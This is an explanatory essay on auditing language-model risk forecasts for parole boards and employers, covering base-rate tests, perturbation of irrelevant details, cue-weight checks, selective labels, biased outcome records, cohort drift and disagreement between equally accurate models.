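A reasonable sample would include a few hundred people with the outcome, which at a 10% base rate requires several thousand files. Few employers have that many, so tests that don't need outcomes are worth running first.

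### Changing the stated base rate

The worked audit can't show why the average forecast is too high. The model may be neglecting the base rate, or it may give high numbers to any question about violence. To find out, the board can give the model the same file twice, stating once that 10% of the people the board releases are reconvicted and once that 30% are. The forecast odds should rise by a factor of (30/70) ÷ (10/90), or 3.9, whatever the file contains. A forecast of 50% should become 79%. If it becomes only 60%, the model has given the change in base rate about 30% of its proper weight.

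Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test on six base models and on versions of them trained further as assistants. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, after reading that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds a model gives for AI authorship by 16, which adds 2.77 to the log odds. The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six assistant versions shifted too much, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by less than half the correct amount.

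Li and Rui had found the opposite error in instruction-tuned models reading stereotyped descriptions, so an auditor should look for both. Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to give extreme token probabilities, since the further-trained models also separated individual texts much more sharply. Gemma 3 4B's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the human share before the AI share, so an auditor should use several phrasings.

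This test assumes that the stated rate changes nothing else, including what the cues mean. It does not show whether the model weights the cues correctly, or uses them at all.

### Adding irrelevant details and removing facts

A detail with no predictive validity should not change the forecast. To test this, the auditor might change the file number, reorder the pages or reword a sentence, and measure how far the forecast moves in log odds. A randomly assigned hobby or postcode is less suitable, because such facts may carry information in real files and the model's input doesn't show that these were assigned at random.

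In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) applied the idea to invented candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote up each candidate's qualifications as bullet points, then made versions with padding, paragraphs, smoother prose or the kind of disorder that document conversion causes. An automatic check discarded versions that had changed the facts. Five small open models, and a sixth model under two prompt formats, scored every CV separately. Changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons between pairs of candidates.

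Some of those changes may only have broken ties or corrected mistakes, so the figures measure instability rather than error. A program can also be stable but inaccurate. Two simple word-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their comparisons but scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs where one was better.

Changing only irrelevant details can be hard. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tried to test whether models favour long CVs, but the longer versions also contained more information about the candidate. A preference for them could have been reasonable, and the study's quality check rejected the test.

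Varying the number of facts the model gets about each person, as Cruz and colleagues did, tests shrinkage more directly. With no facts, the model should forecast the base rate for everyone. With only some of the facts, its forecasts should still follow an exact rule. For example, if 30% of people have a prior conviction, the forecast for someone whose record is unknown should equal 0.3 times the average forecast for people with a conviction plus 0.7 times the average for people without one.

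In the worked audit, the auditor can use this rule to show that the average forecast is too high, without any outcome data. If the model gives 10% for someone when told only that the board released them, its forecasts from the full files should also average 10%, but they average 17.8%. The auditor should delete facts without leaving a trace, because "criminal record: not available" may itself sound suspicious. A model that overreacts can still pass if its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

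### Comparing a cue's weight with its stated validity

Psychologists have long used policy capturing to find out what people rely on when they make judgments. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) explains, researchers collect many judgments of cases whose cues vary, estimate how much weight each cue received, and compare those weights with the ones people report. For a language model, an auditor can add or remove a single cue across a few hundred files, then separately ask the model how common that cue is.

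Suppose the model estimates that 40% of people who reoffend violently, and 20% of those who don't, had a disciplinary offence in prison. The odds of violent reoffending are then 2.7 times as high for people with such an offence as for people without one, because (40/60) ÷ (20/80) ≈ 2.7. Adding the offence to a file with a forecast of 10% should raise the forecast to 23%. If the forecast rises to 44%, the odds have risen sevenfold, and the model has given the offence twice the weight, in log odds, that its own estimates imply. The increase should be smaller if the rest of the file contains much of the same information.

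The questions should go into separate conversations because their order can affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that someone who had performed surgery was the doctor. It answered 100% in all 210 trials when it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when those questions came last. Asking for counts out of 10,000 may prevent the infinite likelihood ratios mentioned earlier.

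Asking a model to explain its forecast is a poor substitute for measuring how much weight it gives each fact. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations of income predictions were disproportionately likely to mislead about the effect of education, though not about race, sex or age. Asking a model how well it will perform is no better. Ren and colleagues had models predict their own AUC or rate their skill at a task, and these answers were less reliable guides to performance than how widely the forecasts varied. This variation can help an organisation choose which tasks to test, but an overconfident model's forecasts also vary widely.

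The table shows how the tests would treat five simplified models. "Pass" means that the test would show no clear error.

| What the model does | Changed base rate | Irrelevant detail | Empty file | Weight compared with stated validity | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the stated base rate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Calibrated, but no better than the base rate |
| Doubles the weight of every cue | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Slope of 0.5 |
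| Ignores the base rate | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Slope of 1, wrong average |
| Reacts to wording and layout | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Slope below 1 |
| Consistently believes that a weak cue is strong | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Slope below 1 |

If a model applies a false belief consistently, you can detect it only by comparing the model's forecasts with outcomes. In Lowe and colleagues' study, for example, criminal histories misled GPT-4o mini about defendants. Laubrock found a more extreme case in short chat messages, where most of the further-trained models treated long words and frequent nouns as signs of AI authorship, although the AI-written messages used more verbs.

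### Replacing the memorised problems

To test a model for base-rate neglect in general, a laboratory needs problems the model was not trained on. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues built a generator for such problems in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*. Each item gives the sizes of two groups and one adjective describing a person, then asks which group the person probably belongs to. For example, a study contains 50 computer programmers and 950 hippies, and person G is nerdy.

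To measure the strength of each stereotype, they had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B rate from 0 to 100 how well an adjective fits a typical member of a group. They averaged 20 ratings and divided by 100, treating the result as the probability that a member has the trait. Each item consists of two groups and an adjective, and its strength is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities. The 58 groups form 1,653 pairs, and 66 adjectives for each pair make 109,098 items. The ratings cost about $54 with GPT-4 and $1.42 with Llama, compared with an estimated $320 for human ratings of similar quality.

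GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 50 people. In a second experiment, 151 people each solved 240 of the problems, and the measured strength predicted their choices well. Researchers had written 88 older items to evoke strong stereotypes, but the method showed that some did not. The items' likelihood ratios ranged from about 1 (a helpful person who is either a consultant or an aerobics instructor) to almost 9 (a loud person who is either a high school coach or a librarian).

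An auditor could draw items evenly from weak to strong stereotypes, present each with several base rates, ask for probabilities and fit Grether's equation. If "nerdy" fits 80% of programmers and 10% of construction workers, and a group of 1,000 has 50 programmers and 950 construction workers, the probability that a nerdy member is a programmer should be 30%. With 500 of each, it should be 89%. The estimated weight on the base rate doesn't depend on the accuracy of the ratings, because the likelihood ratio cancels when the same item is compared across base rates. The auditor could also check whether that weight falls as the stereotype gets stronger, as Li and Rui's results suggest it would.

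The weight on the cue is harder to interpret. The ratings come from a prompt for common stereotypes "rather than factual attributes of the groups", so a model that matches them perfectly may still be wrong about real programmers. A typicality rating of 80 also doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of the group has the trait. Future models may train on the database because it is public, but its R package, baserater, can generate new items with other groups or in other languages. Even a model that does well on these items may forecast poorly from a ten-page file, which contains far more than one adjective.

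### People whose outcomes nobody sees

The parole board's 1,000 cases leave out everyone it refused to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this selective labels problem with the example of bail, as Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) did when they named it. A released defendant may or may not commit another crime, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Employers have the same problem with rejected applicants. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system the evaluator hopes to improve.

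Suppose the board refused release to 75 other people to whom the model would also have given 50%. Among the 125 it released, 25 were reconvicted. If none of the 75 would have been reconvicted, the true rate for all 200 is 12.5%, and if all of them would have been, it is 50%, so the model's forecast could still be right. If the refused people resemble the released ones, the rate is 20%, but the board may have refused them because of something at the hearing that isn't in the file.

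*Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges of this kind for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost, so an organisation can see where to collect more data. An employer could collect some of these outcomes by hiring a few applicants it would normally reject, but a court has much less freedom to experiment.

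A court can use differences between judges to test an algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. They had an algorithm choose which of them to detain until it matched the detention rate of stricter judges, then compared its results with theirs. This method needs outcomes only for released defendants, and it works if lenient and strict judges see similar cases. But it tests whether the algorithm's ranking would improve decisions, and it can't calibrate forecasts for people whom even the most lenient judges detain.

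### Records that miss or distort the outcome

Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two districts reoffend violently, but the police catch 80% of offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The records will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model that correctly forecasts 10% in both places will seem to overestimate the risk, especially in the second district. Adjusting its forecasts to match each district's records would make them less accurate, and collecting more cases would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

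Adding facts to the file may not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that an algorithm should use all the available data. If the records are distorted, an extra fact such as a person's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest because it indicates where the police patrol.

Return to prison is also a flawed measure. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that courts are slow, so someone may go back to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. They studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. With specialists in sentence enforcement, they wrote a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending, revised it until its labels matched the specialists' own, and used it to label 17,542 releases.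 *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) instead presents software that statistically models and corrects for misclassified outcomes in records, but the paper's analysis of pretrial data still covers only people whom the courts released.

### When the population changes

An audit can also go out of date. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested models fitted to people from Chicago born between 1979 and 1988 on others born in the mid-1990s. A model with a few classic risk factors overpredicted the younger group's arrests between the ages of 17 and 24 by about 89%, and its AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

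The reported slope fell from 0.97 to 0.53, but both values come from lines fitted without an intercept. A slope of 0.53 from such a fit means arrests were about half as common as forecast. It doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were too spread out.

Lowering every forecast to match the new arrest rate would not fully solve the problem, because the relation between risk factors and arrest had changed too. Of the younger people whom the older group's models placed in the top quarter for risk, models fitted to the younger group placed only 53% there on average. A language model learns from text written over many years, so its forecasts may also reflect outdated relations. The parole board should therefore repeat its audit on recent releases, although it must wait two years to learn each outcome.

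### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can pass the same audit and still give the same person different predictions. If each gives wrong yes-or-no predictions for 100 of 1,000 people, those may be the same 100 people. But if the two groups don't overlap, the models disagree about 200 people, whose predictions depend on which model the board bought.

Singh and Castillo searched for many similarly accurate versions of a simple scoring formula for the Catalan data. The versions agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case, so disagreement may be a smaller problem in practice. But these formulas were closely related and used the same 43 facts. Language models that read free text and are given different prompts have more ways to differ.

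The board can measure this by running every model and prompt that passes its audit and recording how much each person's forecast varies. Averaging the forecasts is a sensible remedy, because the Brier score of an average is never worse than the average of the separate scores. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk level any model assigns, partly because averages are harder to explain. Their policy gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but the lowest of several sound forecasts will usually be too low. A board that adopts it should keep the averaged probability for its calibration checks and apply the lowest-risk rule only when deciding whom to release.
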